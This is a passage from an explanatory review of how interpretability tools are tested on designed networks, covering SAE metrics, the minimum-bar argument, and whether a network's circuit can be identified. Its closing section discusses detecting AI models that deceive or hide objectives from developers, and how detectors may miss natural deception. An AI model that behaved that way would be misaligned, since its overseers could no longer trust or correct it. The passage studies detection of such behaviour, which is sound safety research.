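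The agreement depends on the settings of the artificial dataset. When Chanin varied them, including how often the features were active, the correlation between SCR and the MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who happened to choose the most favourable settings would have endorsed SCR. Since nobody knows the right settings, a conclusion from one artificial dataset is provisional.

A metric can also pass tests on artificial data and still miss a serious fault. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE for Gemma 2, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but wrote the wrong direction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation gave the damaged SAE nearly the same score as the original, because they depend only on when latents are active. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and TPP and SCR, the two metrics that had done worst against the known features, fell to about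 zero.

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six metrics, although it was also poor at separating similar SAEs. On several of the others, a different one of the same four Matryoshka variants scored best in each of three training runs. This makes small improvements found on artificial data hard to confirm. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support SynthSAEBench partly by its agreement with SAEBench, and Chanin then used SynthSAEBench data to judge SAEBench's metrics.

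### The minimum-bar argument

The researchers who build these tests do not claim that passing them is enough to show that a tool works on language models. Lindner and colleagues describe success on compiled transformers as a minimum bar, Gupta and colleagues present InterpBench as a form of worst-case analysis, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "lower-bound test". All three groups reason that designed networks are easier to interpret, so a tool that fails on one will probably fail on a language model too, while a pass is only weak evidence that it will work there.

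As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 tools are tested on designed networks, and half of them would work on language models. If 95 of those 100 pass, along with 60 of the other 100, a tool that passes has a 61% chance (95/155) of working on language models, up from 50% before the test. Only 5 of the 45 tools that fail would work, so failing lowers the chance to 11%.

Now suppose that the designed network has some artefact that makes 30 of the 100 working tools fail. The pass rate for the other tools stays at 60%. The table adds an extremely easy test for comparison:

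| | Working tools that pass | Other tools that pass | Chance of working after a pass | Chance of working after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test that nearly everything passes | 100% | 95% | 51% | 0% |
| Minimum bar as intended | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Minimum bar with an artefact | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |

With the artefact, a failure is hardly informative. The artefact could also hurt the other tools. If it lowered both pass rates in the same proportion, a tool that passed would still have a 61% chance of working, but one that failed would have a 35% chance instead of 11%. The argument that failures count heavily therefore depends on the strong assumption that the designed network is easier than a language model in every respect that affects the tool.

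None of the tests clearly meets that condition:

| Test | Easier than a language model | Possibly harder |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled transformers | Few components, clean weights, no superposition | A tool may rely on properties that only training produces |
| InterpBench | Small circuits, one task per network | Very small gradients, which may handicap tools that use them |
| SynthSAEBench | Every feature is one fixed direction | The guessed hierarchy and correlations may be too strong |
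| Planted behaviours | Narrow training often leaves readable traces | Training can damage the network and obscure the behaviour |

Edge activation patching is an example of the problem, since it scored below random on a designed model but came first on GPT-2 small for the same task. This one case doesn't refute the general argument, especially as the method then did badly on Qwen 2.5, but it does mean that researchers have to find out why a tool failed before rejecting it. The failure should count against the tool if its cause is also present in language models, as context distortion seems to be, but not if the cause is a mismatched answer key or an unusual gradient.

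Low scores on SynthSAEBench are stronger evidence of SAE failures than low scores on the others, because every feature in it is a direction, which rules out non-directional features as the cause. This does not show that the same weakness limits SAEs on language models, where features might be less hierarchical or less correlated and the main obstacle might be something else.

### The trade-off between realism and certainty

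Better designed networks might meet the condition, but making them poses a dilemma. Researchers who train a network in a realistic way cannot be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the algorithm and the training method may not be realistic. A benchmark for a language model's abilities doesn't have this difficulty, because solving the problems is direct evidence of the ability. A higher score on InterpBench is only indirect evidence that a tool works, so researchers who simply try to raise it may end up with a tool that suits InterpBench.

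The hopeful reply is that InterpBench at least turns many vague doubts about interpretability into one engineering problem, making a designed network realistic enough, that people could work on step by step. There has been some progress of this kind, from compiled transformers to SIIT networks and then to the revised SIIT procedure.

Working step by step, however, requires a way to tell whether each new version is more realistic, and Gupta and colleagues' measures could not distinguish networks with the prescribed circuit from those without it. It would be more useful to test whether tools rank in the same order on the designed network as on several language models. *MIB* comes close to providing this test, but ranking tools on language models requires a separate standard for judging them, and faithfulness is a doubtful one.

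### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues found that many explanations fit their very small networks equally well, and this problem would remain even if a designed network were perfectly realistic. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would single out its true value. Behaviour and ablation results often do not identify a network's mechanism in this sense.

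A network built to implement one circuit may also have other valid descriptions. If a tool returns a different circuit that passes every test of behaviour, it may score poorly only because the makers chose another valid description as the correct answer. This is less of a problem when the makers have checked that components outside the intended circuit have no effect, because any circuit that relies on them is then wrong. In some InterpBench models, however, ablating the outside components together does have an effect, which makes the problem worse.

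The problem may persist in larger models. Sheng and Fu (2026) report in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that Chen and colleagues have argued that a large language model can have several faithful circuits with different structures for the same task.

Sheng and Fu studied a related difficulty, that two researchers can examine the same results and still disagree about whether two networks share a circuit. They trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. The task has a known structure; for example, proving "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" from *p* and *q* combines a rule for "and" with a rule for "or". The researchers designed only the data and, in some versions, fixed most of the weights at zero. They did not prescribe a circuit.

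Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from a dense network and a sparse one and measured the overlap. The two circuits looked very similar when compared by their ten most important attention heads, but many heads had equal scores, and the procedure always broke ties in the same way. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was low throughout and sometimes close to chance. Any claim that a language model contains the same circuit as a designed network would depend on choices such as how to break ties and whether to compare heads or groups of connections.

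Claims about what components do may be easier to test than claims about which circuit is right. Some components appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in those for single rules. Ablating them in a sparse network made it worse at combined proofs but left its accuracy on single rules largely intact. A prediction about how ablation changes behaviour can be correct even if other circuits would explain the network equally well.

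### Tools for detecting deception

These problems matter in practice for tools meant to detect deception in AI systems, such as when a model gives answers it represents as false or hides an objective from its developers. None of the compiled or semi-synthetic transformers described so far performs a task that involves deception. They can test whether a tool finds circuits or features in general, but only networks with planted behaviours can test whether it detects something like deception. Those networks lack a known mechanism, and planting a behaviour can make it easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself.

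The main worry is that a tool will miss real deception. Investigators can follow up an alarm with other tests, but they may have no reason to look further when the tool finds nothing, so they need to know how often it misses. Miss rates measured on planted cases can be misleading. In tests by Szablewski and colleagues, activation oracles identified a quirk only about 40% as often when a model had learned it from another model's answers as when the quirk had been trained in directly.

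Suppose a detector catches 90% of models with planted deception and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and one model in ten is deceptive. If the detector caught natural deception at the same rate, a clean result would lower the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 1%. If its detection rate fell to about 36%, the same proportional drop as the activation oracles had, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 7%. These numbers are invented apart from the proportional drop, and nobody knows the detection rate for natural deception.

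Having several valid explanations matters less for detecting deception than for other uses, because a detector only needs some signal inside the model that reliably accompanies deception. Incomplete explanations are more dangerous. A circuit can reproduce a model's answers on nearly all prompts but omit a component that matters only in the rare situations where the model deceives. If those situations make up one prompt in 1,000, a test on 100 random prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of them. A high faithfulness score on ordinary prompts therefore does not guarantee that the circuit contains the component an auditor is looking for.
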